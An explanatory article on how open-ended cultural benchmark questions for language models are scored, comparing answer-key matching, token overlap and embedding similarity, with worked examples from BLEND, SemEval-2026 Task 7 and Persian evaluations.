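# Exact match, embedding scores and model judges for open-ended cultural questions: what each measures and misses

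## What an open-ended cultural question asks of a scorer

An open-ended cultural question is a test question about everyday life in a particular place. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, has to answer it in its own words. The question might be about what children eat at school, how a guest greets an elder, or what a family does after a death. Researchers collect hundreds of these questions into benchmarks, which are fixed tests for comparing models. Having people mark every answer costs too much, so researchers leave most of the marking to a scorer, a procedure that takes an answer and returns a mark, usually automatically. Many scorers use an answer key, the set of reference answers that count as correct for a question. Benchmark builders usually collect these answers from local people.

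Multiple choice would make marking trivial, but the options give away much of the answer. *MyCulture* (Hew, Low and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on questions about Malaysian culture that call for selecting, ordering or matching statements. When the models had to put the answer together themselves instead of choosing among ready-made combinations, every one lost at least 17 points. Some of that drop comes from fewer lucky guesses, since a blind guess succeeds one time in four with four options but one time in fifteen when the model must pick the right subset of four statements. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that is harder to attribute to luck. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, picked the right option on 99% of the English questions about the Igbo of southern Nigeria. Yet when native speakers rated written explanations,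 most of the eight models in the study showed severe gaps in cultural knowledge, in English as well as in Igbo.

Multiple choice may still be enough to rank cultures by how well models know them. In *BLEND*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked models about everyday life in 16 countries and regions, using both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The average scores in English on the two formats were almost perfectly correlated across those places. But multiple choice cannot show what a model would write when someone asks a question without listing possible answers.

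### Why the answers are hard to mark

Myung and colleagues' question templates include "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?", which has no single expected answer. Five native speakers each gave up to three answers per question, and the most popular answer received an average of 3.16 votes out of five. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, extended the benchmark to more than 30 language-culture pairs for a public competition, and they state that there were "no objectively correct or incorrect answers". They still had to mark each submission right or wrong, which they did by comparing it with the local speakers' answers. A score on such a test therefore measures agreement with a handful of people, and it measures knowledge of the culture only to the extent that they represent it.

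It is doubtful how well five people can represent a country. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) put 611 questions to five people in each of five regions of India, and counted a region as having an answer only if at least four of its five people agreed. All five regions had an answer to 132 of the questions, and they had the same answer to 52 of those, or 39.4%. For the most common gift to new parents, people in the North named jewelry, in the South bangles, in the East and West clothes, and in Central India jewelry and sweets. The study counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers, and a looser rule would raise the percentage. But the percentage also leaves out every question on which fewer than four people in some region agreed. Either way, an answer key for "India" that lists all the regional answers will accept a Southern answer to a question about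 the North, while a key that picks one of them will mark answers from most of the country wrong.

A scorer also has to handle differences in wording. "Go to bed" and "sleep" can be the same answer, and Ousidhoum and colleagues list "durén", "duren" and "buah duren" as ways of writing one fruit, the durian. They merge "apple" with "apples" but keep "fruit" apart from "mango", which is far more specific. Scoring answers in Amharic, Basque and Tamil requires the same kinds of decisions as scoring them in English.

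Some questions do not apply to the place they are about. Uzor and colleagues object that the benchmark of Myung and colleagues includes a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people do not celebrate Thanksgiving. The best answer is that people there do not celebrate it, but a scorer built to match the name of a dish cannot reward that answer.

The cases that are hardest to score contain no false statement. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors in long answers, describes a story set in Bangladesh whose character sits in a coffee shop, where any local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Another story uses jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Coffee shops exist in Bangladesh and jasmine grows in Indonesia, so a fact-checker would pass both stories. These errors of connotation or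 fit are called thick errors, while errors such as wrong facts and grammar mistakes are called thin errors.

### Three kinds of question

These difficulties do not fall evenly, and a scorer that suits one kind of question can be useless for another.

Questions about simple everyday facts call for a word or phrase, such as a snack, a dinner time or the name of a festival. These answers are short enough to compare with a list of accepted answers. Most problems then come from the list, which may leave out good answers or good ways of writing them.

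Judgements about norms come with reasons. In *CURE*, Vo and Koyejo (2026) give a model a short scene, ask whether somebody's behaviour is acceptable in that community, and ask for two to four sentences of explanation. The label and the explanation need different scorers. *CURE* checks the label by exact match and uses another language model to score the explanation. The label alone is weak evidence because 65% of the scenes in one of the four datasets follow the norm, so a model that always answered "yes" would be right 65% of the time. Questions about meaning also call for explanations. Uzor and colleagues ask, for instance, how an Igbo family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. Their raters grade cultural truth separately from quality of language, since a fluent sentence can give a wrong reason.

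Long texts, such as advice, stories and lists of ideas, have no ordinary answer key. Two good stories about the same festival may share almost no sentences. The responses in *JuICE* average 32 sentences, and human checkers confirmed about seven errors in each, counting mistakes of language and logic as well as cultural ones. A single score for the whole text would not show where those errors are or how much they matter, so the raters highlighted the faulty passages.

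### Three families of scorer

*The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) sorts automatic scorers by what they compute: overlap between text strings, distance between numerical representations of meaning, or a language model's judgment.

Matching is the oldest approach and needs the least computation. It compares the wording of an answer with an answer key, without regard to meaning. A program first normalises the answer, for instance by converting capitals to lower case, stripping accents or reducing words to their dictionary form. Exact match then gives 1 if the normalised answer is identical to an entry in the key and 0 otherwise. Containment match gives 1 if the answer contains any entry. *LoraxBench* (2025), a test suite for 20 Indonesian languages, uses containment for its open questions.

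Embedding scorers are meant to compare texts by meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, built so that texts with related meanings have embeddings that are close together. The scorer embeds the answer and a reference answer, and the similarity score measures how close the two embeddings are. A variant compares the answer with the question instead, giving a relevance score that measures how closely the answer fits the question, whether or not it is true. Both scores are graded, so marking an answer right or wrong also requires a cut-off.

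A model judge is a language model that grades an answer, given the question and a set of grading instructions. The instructions may include a reference answer, a rubric (a written list of criteria or scales), or both. *LoraxBench* uses containment match and a model judge that grades from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (completely right). Madhusudan and colleagues' judge gives full, half or no marks. A judge can account for paraphrase and context, but its own knowledge of the culture also affects the score. *CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions about local knowledge, compares scorers from all three families with human judgements of the same answers.

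### Six answers to one question

In this invented example, the question is "What is a common snack for school children in this place?" Five local people supplied the answer key, which has two entries, "samosa" and "banana". The last column gives the verdict of a local rater, someone who grades answers about a culture they have lived in for much of their life.

| | Answer | Local rater's verdict |
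|---|---|---|
| (a) | "samosa" | Right |
| (b) | "fried samosas, usually" | Right |
| (c) | "spring roll" | Wrong: a related food, but not a common school snack there |
| (d) | A list of five foods that includes samosa | Partly right |
| (e) | A polite paragraph saying that snacks vary by family and reflect local tradition | Wrong: it names no snack |
| (f) | A snack that is truly common there but that no annotator named | Right |

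Sensible raters would disagree only about (d). A visitor who wanted to know what to bring would accept it because the list includes samosa, while a teacher marking a test might suspect that the other four foods were added to raise the chance of a match. Myung and colleagues found that GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in their study, tended to give long lists when it had too little information about a culture. Answer (e) is a generic answer, which may be entirely true but would fit many cultures equally well. Answer (f) shows a fault in the key, since five people asked for a few snacks each will not think of everything.

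### Counting a scorer's mistakes

A false accept is a wrong answer that the scorer marks as right, as would happen if "spring roll" got through. A false reject is a right answer that the scorer marks as wrong, the likely fate of (f). To see how the usual statistics treat these mistakes, suppose that a scorer and a panel of local raters mark the same 100 answers, again with invented numbers:

| | Scorer accepts | Scorer rejects |
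|---|---|---|
| Raters accept | 30 | 20 |
| Raters reject | 10 | 40 |

The scorer makes 10 false accepts and 20 false rejects. It marks 40% of the answers as right, while the raters would mark 50%. Although it mismarks 30 answers, its total is off by only ten points because the false accepts and false rejects partly cancel. If it had made 20 of each, its total would have matched the raters'.

Rejecting good answers also makes a low score harder to interpret. In the competition run by Ousidhoum and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a baseline, averaged 92.7% on multiple choice and 59.5% on short answers, many of them in local languages. Part of that gap comes from knowledge the model could not produce without answer choices, but part may come from good answers that the scorer rejected, and the two averages don't show how much each contributed.

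Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, here 30 of 40, or 0.75. Recall is the share of right answers that the scorer accepts, here 30 of 50, or 0.60. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35, or 0.67, and it stays low if either of them is low. What these statistics measure depends on what one is trying to find. *JuICE* applies them to errors instead of right answers, so precision is the share of flagged passages that contain a real error, and recall is the share of real errors that the judge flagged.

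Kappa measures the agreement between two raters after correcting for the agreement expected by chance. The formula is κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed share of agreement and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. In the table, the scorer and the raters agree on 70 of 100 answers. Since the scorer accepts 40% and the raters 50%, the agreement expected by chance is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A scorer that accepted all 100 answers would have a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, the same F1 as the scorer in the table, but its kappa would be 0.

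Correlation suits graded marks. Pearson's r, the usual version, runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the two marks for answer i, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. If people give three answers 2, 3 and 4 points and a judge gives them 1, 2 and 3, r is 1, although the two never agree and kappa is −0.29. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) objects to relying on correlation alone because a judge can correlate perfectly with people while being consistently too harsh or too lenient. A uniformly harsh judge still ranks models correctly, but it will undercount the answers a local reader would accept.

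All of these figures also depend on who the human raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with the ratings of two panels. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers, even though each panel's combined ratings were reliable. The problem is probably worse for cultural questions than for summaries, because raters from two regions of one country may disagree and both be right.

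## Building the answer key and matching answers to it

A matching scorer's only information about a culture is its answer key, so the quality of the key limits the quality of the scores. *BLEND*, a benchmark of everyday knowledge in 16 countries and regions, is a good case to follow from start to finish because Myung and colleagues published their guidelines, vote counts and scoring formula.

### Collecting the answers

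At least two native speakers from each place wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six topics, such as food, family and work. Under the guidelines, they were to avoid yes-or-no questions and stereotypes and to ask for short, concrete answers. The researchers removed duplicates and any question that could apply to only one country, then turned the rest into 500 templates. Native speakers translated the templates, so people in all 16 places answered the same 500 questions.

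The five people who answered each question had lived in the place for more than half their lives, except in North Korea, where three of the five had not. They wrote in their own language, without search engines or chatbots, and their answers had to be specific. Under the guidelines, "18:00" is an acceptable answer for the time when people leave work, but a sentence saying that some people leave at 5:30 and others at 6:00 is not. Requiring specific answers makes them easier to match, but it also keeps any statement that practice varies out of the key.

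Annotators without an answer could say that they did not know, that the question had no specific answer, or that it did not apply to their culture. When someone chose "I don't know", the researchers discarded the response and asked another person. They stopped when they had five valid responses or when more than five people had said they did not know. The scoring skips a question if three or more annotators did not know the answer.

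One or two annotators from each place then removed answers that made no sense, grouped different wordings of the same answer, and translated everything into English. The finished key lists each answer with its number of votes. For common food in South Korean school cafeterias, "kimchi" has four votes and "rice" has three. Some mistakes remained. For example, the key for Iran includes "English" as an answer to a question about which languages schools teach besides English.

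How the researchers recruited the five people also affects the answer key. In eight places they used Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants, and drew on pools of 40 to 119 people, so different questions had different panels. In the other eight, which include Ethiopia, Assam and Northern Nigeria, they recruited five people directly, and the same five answered every question. All five Ethiopians were men, all five Assamese were women, and everyone from Azerbaijan and West Java was under 30. If such a panel knows little about weddings or retirement, that affects every question on the subject. There is also nobody to replace a panel member who has no answer. In Northern Nigeria, an average of 1.91 people per question gave no answer, so a typical key there comes from about three people.

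### What a panel of five leaves out

Across the benchmark, the most popular answer received an average of 3.16 votes out of five, with regional averages ranging from 3.50 in South Korea to 2.78 in Northern Nigeria. When answers vary this much, five people will often miss one that many others would have given.

Let p be the share of local people who would name a particular answer if asked. The chance that one person does not name it is 1 − p. If researchers choose n people at random and independently, the chance that none of them names it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an answer that 15% of people would name, a panel of five misses it with probability 0.85⁵, or about 44%.

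| Share who would name the answer | Missed by 3 people | Missed by 5 | Missed by 10 | Missed by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 15% | 61% | 44% | 20% | 4% |
| 30% | 34% | 17% | 3% | under 1% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | under 1% | under 1% |

A panel would need 19 people to bring the risk of missing the 15% answer below 5%. Real panels probably miss answers more often than the table shows, because their members are not independent. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that some annotators came from the same locality, and a second person from the same town and age group is less likely to add a new answer than someone from a different background.

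An answer that only 15% of people would name may still be one that most would accept, because naming an answer is much harder than recognising it. Nearly everyone in a town might agree that boiled eggs are a common school snack, although few would think of eggs when asked for one. Almost any local reader would then accept "boiled eggs" from a model, but the answer would still have a good chance of being marked wrong.

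With a small panel, odd answers can also enter the key. The short-answer score in *BLEND* doesn't use vote counts, so an answer that one person gave counts as much as one that all five gave. An answer that only 2% of people would name has about a 10% chance of entering the key, so if a question has 20 such answers, about two will get in. Requiring two votes would cut the chance for each to 0.4%, which would keep nearly all of them out. But it would also raise the chance of losing the 15% answer from 44% to 84%. With five people, reducing one error increases the other, so the benchmark builder needs a larger panel to reduce both.

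### Questions that do not fit the place

Asking the same questions everywhere lets researchers compare places, but some of the questions make no sense in some places. Besides the question about Thanksgiving dishes in Northern Nigeria, Uzor and colleagues found one about how people there celebrate Halloween, although people there don't celebrate it. The filtering step could not catch these questions because it removed only those that fit a single country, and Thanksgiving and Halloween fit more than one.

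Letting annotators say that a question does not apply gives some protection. On holiday questions, an average of 2.48 of the five Northern Nigerian annotators gave no answer. But if only two of the five opt out, the question stays in the test, and the other three's answers become the key. Myung and colleagues were stricter with their multiple-choice questions, dropping a question for all 16 places if any annotator had marked it as not applicable.

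Translators can also make a question easier when they adapt it to a country. One template asks which perk employees value most. The North Korean version lists three benefits (state provisions, commendations and holidays at a rest home) and asks which matters most. All three are in the answer key, so a model can pass by repeating any of them. A model answering about Britain has to come up with "bonus" or "pension" unaided, yet both scores go into the same comparison of countries.

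### Normalising and comparing

Once the key exists, a program can mark answers in a fraction of a second. It first normalises the answer and every key entry in the same way, so differences in spelling and grammar do not prevent a match.

Lower-casing the text and deleting punctuation turns "Samosas." into "samosas". For languages such as Spanish and Greek, Myung and colleagues also remove accents, since people and models do not always include them. This occasionally merges different words, such as the Spanish "papá" ("dad") and "papa" ("potato" in much of Latin America).

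Next the program deals with word endings. A lemmatiser replaces each word with its dictionary form, so "samosas" becomes "samosa" and "mice" becomes "mouse". A stemmer is cruder and cuts off endings by rule, which works for "samosas" but not for "mice". A tokeniser only splits the text into words. The tools available depend on the language. *BLEND* uses lemmatisers for languages including English, Arabic and Persian, and stemmers for Hausa, Sundanese and Azerbaijani. For Assamese it has only a tokeniser, so an answer with a case ending can fail to match the same noun without one. It also has only a tokeniser for Chinese, but this matters little because Chinese words hardly change form.

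The last step is the comparison. In their main text, Myung and colleagues write that a response is correct if it is among the annotators' responses, which sounds like exact match. The formula in their appendix defines a looser rule:

s(y) = 1 if some a in A satisfies a ⊆ y, and 0 otherwise

In this containment match, y is the model's answer, A is the answer key and a ⊆ y means that the answer includes the entry a. The score for a country is the percentage of questions with s = 1, averaged over two prompts. One prompt asks for the answer directly, and the other asks the model to play a local person explaining the culture to a foreigner.

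Containment is a reasonable choice here. Both prompts ask for a brief answer, but Myung and colleagues found that models often wrote long sentences anyway, especially in languages where they follow instructions poorly. Exact match would have marked all correct answers inside these sentences as wrong, most often in the languages where models were already weakest.

Containment introduces new false accepts. The sentence "Children there never eat samosas" passes because it contains "samosa". If the program compares letters instead of whole words, "steak" matches "tea". Vague entries in the key make false accepts especially likely. In Northern Nigeria the key for the most valued employee perk is "money", so any answer that mentions money is marked correct. Mistakes in the key also do more harm under containment. Because of the stray "English" in the Iranian key, a model that wrote "Besides English,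 schools teach Japanese" would get the point for repeating part of the question. Long lists of guesses also score well, since only one guess has to match.

Normalising does not match synonyms, so someone has to add them to the key. Annotators can list them by hand, as they did for both versions of the benchmark. In *Return of EM*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) add variants automatically, using the patterns that answers of the same type often follow. A date, for example, has a predictable set of formats. Their expanded keys, combined with a softer form of exact match, did much better than traditional scoring on general question answering. The method adds new ways of writing answers already in the key, so it would not add a snack that no annotator had named.

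### Partial credit for shared words

Unlike exact match and containment match, token F1 gives partial credit based on how many words (or tokens) the answer shares with a reference. Precision is the number of shared words divided by the length of the answer, and recall is that number divided by the length of the reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. When the key has several entries, the scorer normally keeps the highest F1.

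After lemmatising, the answer "fried samosas, usually" and the answer-key entry "samosa" share one word. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 2 × (1/3) × 1 / (4/3), or 0.50.

A fractional token F1 score measures word overlap, though it can look like a measure of partial correctness. Suppose the key for a Chinese holiday is "Spring Festival". The wrong answer "Lantern Festival" scores 0.50 for the shared word "festival", while "Chinese New Year", another name for the right holiday, scores 0. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) examined this problem using more than 23,000 human judgements of answers to SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The judges accepted an answer if it was equivalent to the reference or better. The limitations the study identified in token F1 included this false impression of gradual scoring and the score's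 disregard for the question. Whether "Asia" is an adequate substitute for "Vietnam" depends on the question, but token F1 gives the same score in every case.

ROUGE, a family of scores best known from work on summaries, applies word overlap to longer texts. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and calculates precision and recall from its length. For a one-word reference, its F1 is the same as token F1. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts matching runs of words. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2018) observed in *Adaptations of ROUGE and BLEU to Better Evaluate Machine Reading Comprehension Task* that reading comprehension scoring generally relied on this kind of overlap.

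Word overlap is a poor measure of correctness when one word can make an answer wrong. If the reference is "guests should receive the kola nut before the meal", an answer that replaces "before" with "after" is wrong but has eight of the nine words in the same order, so its ROUGE-L score is 0.89. A correct explanation in different words might score 0.2.

### Scoring the six answers

The key for the invented question about school snacks has two entries, "samosa" and "banana". The table assumes that the list in (d) has exactly five foods, each one word long, and that the paragraph in (e) mentions neither entry.

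| | Answer | Local rater | Exact match | Containment match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | "samosa" | Right | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| (b) | "fried samosas, usually" | Right | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| (c) | "spring roll" | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (d) | A list of five foods that includes samosa | Partly right | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| (e) | A polite paragraph that names no snack | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (f) | A common snack that no annotator named | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

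Exact match rejects (b) only because of its wording. Containment accepts it but also gives full marks to the list in (d). Token F1 ranks the answers sensibly, but a reader who saw 0.50 for (b) would not guess that the answer was completely right.

All three rules reject "spring roll", which is the main argument for matching words. A scorer that rewards closeness in meaning might accept it, because a spring roll and a samosa are both fried, filled snacks. All three rules also reject (f), a good answer that is missing from the key, and no method of comparing strings can fix that.

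### A competition scored by matching

Ousidhoum and colleagues tested this kind of scoring in a large public competition, SemEval-2026 Task 7, part of an annual series in language technology. They extended the benchmark with 17 more language-culture pairs, including Basque, Irish and Moroccan Arabic. Native speakers on the team each recruited five local people, who answered translated or adapted versions of the original questions. The Irish and Basque answer keys therefore cover questions that people elsewhere had thought worth asking. Teams could use any system they had not trained on the data, and 62 made final submissions.

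The organisers marked short answers by what they call exact matching, after lemmatising or stemming and removing accents where the language required it. They do not make clear whether a longer answer containing an entry in the answer key would pass. To be safe, many teams limited their systems to answers of one to three words. That is sensible in a competition, but it means part of a high score may come from matching the format of the key.

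GPT-4.1 averages 59.5% on short answers and 92.7% on multiple choice. The short-answer average covers 31 combinations of language and region, while the multiple-choice average covers 14 places, with all the questions in English. Language doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-4.1's short answers in English for the same 14 places average 59.6%, 33 points below its multiple-choice score.

Guessing explains little of it either. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 92.7% implies that k is about 90%. That figure still overstates what the model could produce unaided, because the wrong options are answers from other countries and the model can eliminate those it recognises as foreign. The multiple-choice questions are also easier in principle. Myung and colleagues excluded questions on which no two annotators agreed,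 and the competition organisers removed questions with more than one right option. The short-answer track kept many of the questions on which local people disagree, and a panel of five is most likely to have missed an acceptable answer on those questions.

The competition results also strongly suggest that the older answers had leaked. The original keys had been public since 2024. On the 16 places they cover, the winning short-answer team, king001, scored between 93.6% and 100%, but on the new data it averaged 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1. It scored 100% for China in Mandarin and 97.8% for Ethiopia in Amharic, compared with 74.2% and 35.4% for GPT-4.1.

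A perfect score on questions like these is suspicious. The most popular answer for China drew an average of only 3.02 votes from five Chinese people, so a sixth Chinese person would surely fail to match the key on some of the 500 questions. King001's scores in English and in the local language were also identical in most of the original places, which is unusual for a system that is working out its answers. Ousidhoum and colleagues think it plausible that developers had trained GPT-5 and Gemini on the earlier data. King001's system also searched a collection of cultural information before answering, which would have had the same effect if the collection included the published answers. The organisers based their main results on the new places only.

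### The croissant and the Persian answers

The organisers chose string matching because, they argue, answers with similar meanings can still be wrong in a cultural test. Their example is that having a croissant for breakfast is not the same as having cake or bread. A scorer that treats all baked goods as close enough would give credit for vagueness that the test should detect.

An answer can be similar in meaning to the correct one and still be wrong, but that doesn't make word matching accurate. A string matcher rejects "bread" for "croissant", but it also rejects any correct synonym missing from the key. Its low rate of false accepts is worthwhile only if it rejects few correct answers.

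Team GUIR checked this for Persian. According to Ousidhoum and colleagues, human annotators scored the team's system 18 percentage points higher than the lemma matcher did. GUIR's official score on Persian short answers was 64.0%. If the 18 points apply to that whole set, people would have accepted about 82% of the answers, and the matcher would have rejected at least 22% of those. That share would be higher if the matcher also accepted some wrong answers.

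GUIR blames the lemmatiser, which has to handle varied spelling in Persian. Writers can attach the plural ending "-hā" to the noun or separate it with a space or a special narrow space, and a program may treat these as different words. But poor lemmatising may not be the only cause, because human raters will also accept a good answer that is missing from the key, which no lemmatiser could match. A team rating its own system might also be generous, and the organisers' summary does not give the number of answers or raters. The figure suggests that false rejects can be common, but it should not be used as a precise correction for Persian. Iranmanesh (2026) proposes a hybrid scorer for Persian that uses more than exact word overlap.

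The original benchmark already contained a middle way between the two positions. To make sure that none of the wrong options in the multiple-choice questions was actually correct, Myung and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether two answers meant the same, and gave it explicit rules. "Football" and "soccer" counted as the same, and so did "fruit" and "apple", because one includes the other. "Banana" and "apple" counted as different. Under such rules a croissant could still differ from a cake, although the general answer "bread" might be accepted. In the short-answer keys, by contrast, the competition organisers treat "fruit" and "mango" as different answers. The people who build the test have to decide how specific an answer must be, and both scoring methods depend on that decision.

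### How uneven errors distort comparisons

If a scorer rejected the same share of right answers everywhere, its scores would be too low but would still rank cultures correctly. The trouble is that the share varies. Let T be the share of answers that are really right, r the share of right answers that the scorer rejects, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The reported score is

S = T(1 − r) + (1 − T)f

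Suppose a model is right 70% of the time about both Britain and Iran, and the scorer never accepts a wrong answer. If the scorer rejects 5% of the right answers in English and 25% in Persian, the reported scores are 66.5% and 52.5%. The scorer's errors alone produce this 14-point gap, which a reader would take for a difference in cultural knowledge. With these error rates, the model could know considerably more about Iran than about Britain and still score lower on Iran.

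Comparing two languages for the same culture has the same weakness. In the competition, GPT-4.1 scored 41.0% on Ireland in Irish and 60.0% in English, but 78.6% on France in French and 67.4% in English. The usual interpretation, that models express local knowledge best in the local language if they speak it well, probably explains part of each gap, but some of it could come from the scoring. The English keys are translations of the local answers. A French person's word for a pastry may match a model's French answer exactly, while its English translation is one of several possible descriptions. Scores in Irish depend on how well the matching program handles Irish grammar.

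The scoring program processes answers about North and South Korea in the same way, so comparing the two seems cleaner, but its errors may still affect them unevenly. In Korean, GPT-4 scored 81.0% on South Korea and 49.3% on North Korea. When Myung and colleagues had people examine GPT-4 answers that the program had marked wrong, 18% of those about North Korea used words that only South Koreans use. Some of these answers may have named the right thing in the wrong vocabulary. A local rater could identify those and decide whether the vocabulary mattered, but the program gives them all zero.

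The number of entries in the key also varies, from an average of 2.55 per question in Ethiopia to 4.65 in Assam. More entries give an answer more chances to match, but this cannot be a dominant effect, since GPT-4 scored only 49% on Assam in Assamese and 81% on South Korea, where keys average 2.83 entries. A short key can mean that people agree, as in South Korea, or that few of them had an answer, as in Northern Nigeria.

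Scoring errors don't account for the large differences. Across all the models that Myung and colleagues tested, the average was 79.2% for the United States in English and 12.2% for Ethiopia in Amharic. To produce that gap alone, the scorer would have had to reject about 85% of the right Amharic answers, far more than GUIR's check suggests for Persian. Models also did worse on underrepresented cultures in the multiple-choice test, which doesn't involve matching words. But if Persian is any guide, string matching alone could produce a difference of 10 or 15 points between two languages.

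## Similarity and relevance scores from embeddings

An embedding scorer can accept "Chinese New Year" when the answer key has "Spring Festival", but a string matcher rejects it. A similarity score requires an answer key, while a relevance score doesn't because it compares the answer with the question.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

An embedding model, the neural network that produces embeddings, often gives each text several hundred numbers. These define an arrow, or vector, in a space with that many dimensions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

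cos(a, b) = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors and not on their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

This two-dimensional example uses invented vectors to show the arithmetic. Let the key entry "samosa" be (4, 3), which has length 5. If "spring roll" is (5, 12), which has length 13, their cosine similarity is (4 × 5 + 3 × 12) / (5 × 13) = 56/65, or about 0.86.

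| Answer | Invented vector | Cosine with "samosa" | Local rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fried samosas, usually" | (3, 4) | 0.96 | Right |
| "spring roll" | (5, 12) | 0.86 | Wrong |
| "boiled eggs" | (7, 24) | 0.80 | Right, but missing from the key |

Turning a cosine into a verdict requires a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.85, the scorer accepts the samosas and the spring roll and rejects the eggs, which makes one false accept (the spring roll) and one false reject (the eggs). Raising the cut-off to 0.90 rejects the spring roll, but the eggs are still rejected. Lowering it to 0.75 accepts the eggs, but the spring roll is still accepted. No cut-off marks all three correctly, because the spring roll scores higher than the eggs.

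### BERTScore

One vector for a whole answer can hide the word that matters. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, compare the texts token by token instead. They use BERT, a language model that gives each token a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence, and calculate the cosine between every token in the reference and every token in the answer. Each token then keeps only its best match in the other text:

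R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/|y|) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Here x is the reference, y is the answer, and |x| and |y| are their lengths in tokens. R is recall, P is precision, and the final score is usually their F1. Suppose the cosines with "samosa" are 0.50 for "fried", 0.95 for "samosas" and 0.30 for "usually" (invented values). Recall is 0.95, precision is the average of the three, 0.58, and F1 is 0.72.

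The method can recognise a paraphrase that word overlap misses. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars". Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore correlated better with human judgements than existing scores did in tests on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems. Those outputs were mostly whole sentences, though, and a one-word answer gives BERT little context.

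Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so even unrelated sentences can get a score that looks high. Zhang and colleagues therefore average the scores of a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline b, and rescale each score to (score − b) / (1 − b). If b were 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.50. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read without changing which answer ranks higher. Because b differs between languages and embedding models, a cut-off of 0.85 on raw scores may be strict with one model and lenient with another.

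### Why near misses score highly

Embedding models learn from the contexts in which words appear. BERT, for example, is trained to predict a hidden word from the rest of the sentence. Samosas, spring rolls and sandwiches all fit the gap in "She packed a ___ for the school break", so they tend to end up with similar vectors. The same is true of engagement parties and weddings, or of a mother's brother and a father's brother.

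Cultural questions often depend on these distinctions. For example, it may matter a great deal which uncle gives the bride a present. A model that doesn't know the local snack will usually guess another snack, so its wrong answers tend to be the ones a similarity score is least able to separate from right ones. The croissant example from Ousidhoum and colleagues illustrates this problem, but they did not measure how often it occurs.

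Mehta, Ojo and Curry (2026), in *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*, tested whether scorers can detect when a rewrite changes an answer's meaning. They had a small language model rewrite reference answers in eight ways, such as replacing words with synonyms, adding a negation or changing a number. They selected 500 rewrites and checked by hand whether each one kept the original meaning. They then calculated each scorer's AUC, the chance that a rewrite with the same meaning scores higher than one with a different meaning. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5.

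BERTScore did best overall, and its recall version reached 0.771 on synonyms. On negation, the recall version fell to 0.297 and the precision version to 0.381. Both are worse than guessing, because rewrites with a different meaning usually scored higher than those that kept the meaning. A likely reason is that adding "not" leaves nearly every other word in place, while a faithful paraphrase changes many. A model judge scored 0.695 on negation. On changed numbers, a scorer based on embedding similarity got 0.111.

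These were general-knowledge questions, but cultural answers depend on the same details. Removing "not" from "Guests do not take off their shoes" reverses its meaning. Many questions about daily life ask for a time, and 18:00 may be right where 20:00 is wrong.

### A test on Persian

String matching seems to reject many good answers in Persian, so an embedding scorer has more to gain there than in English. Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *TARAZ*, built one and ran it on 15 models: four closed models, five with downloadable weights and six that developers had adapted to Persian. They used three sets of questions:

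- The 500 Persian questions from *BLEND*, with an average of 3.7 accepted answers each.
- PerCul-SAQ, 592 short stories that each describe something from Iranian life without naming it. The model has to name it, and the key has one answer.
- ISN-SAQ, 535 questions about social norms, also with one answer each. One asks what people commonly do when shopping in a bazaar, and the answer is bargaining.

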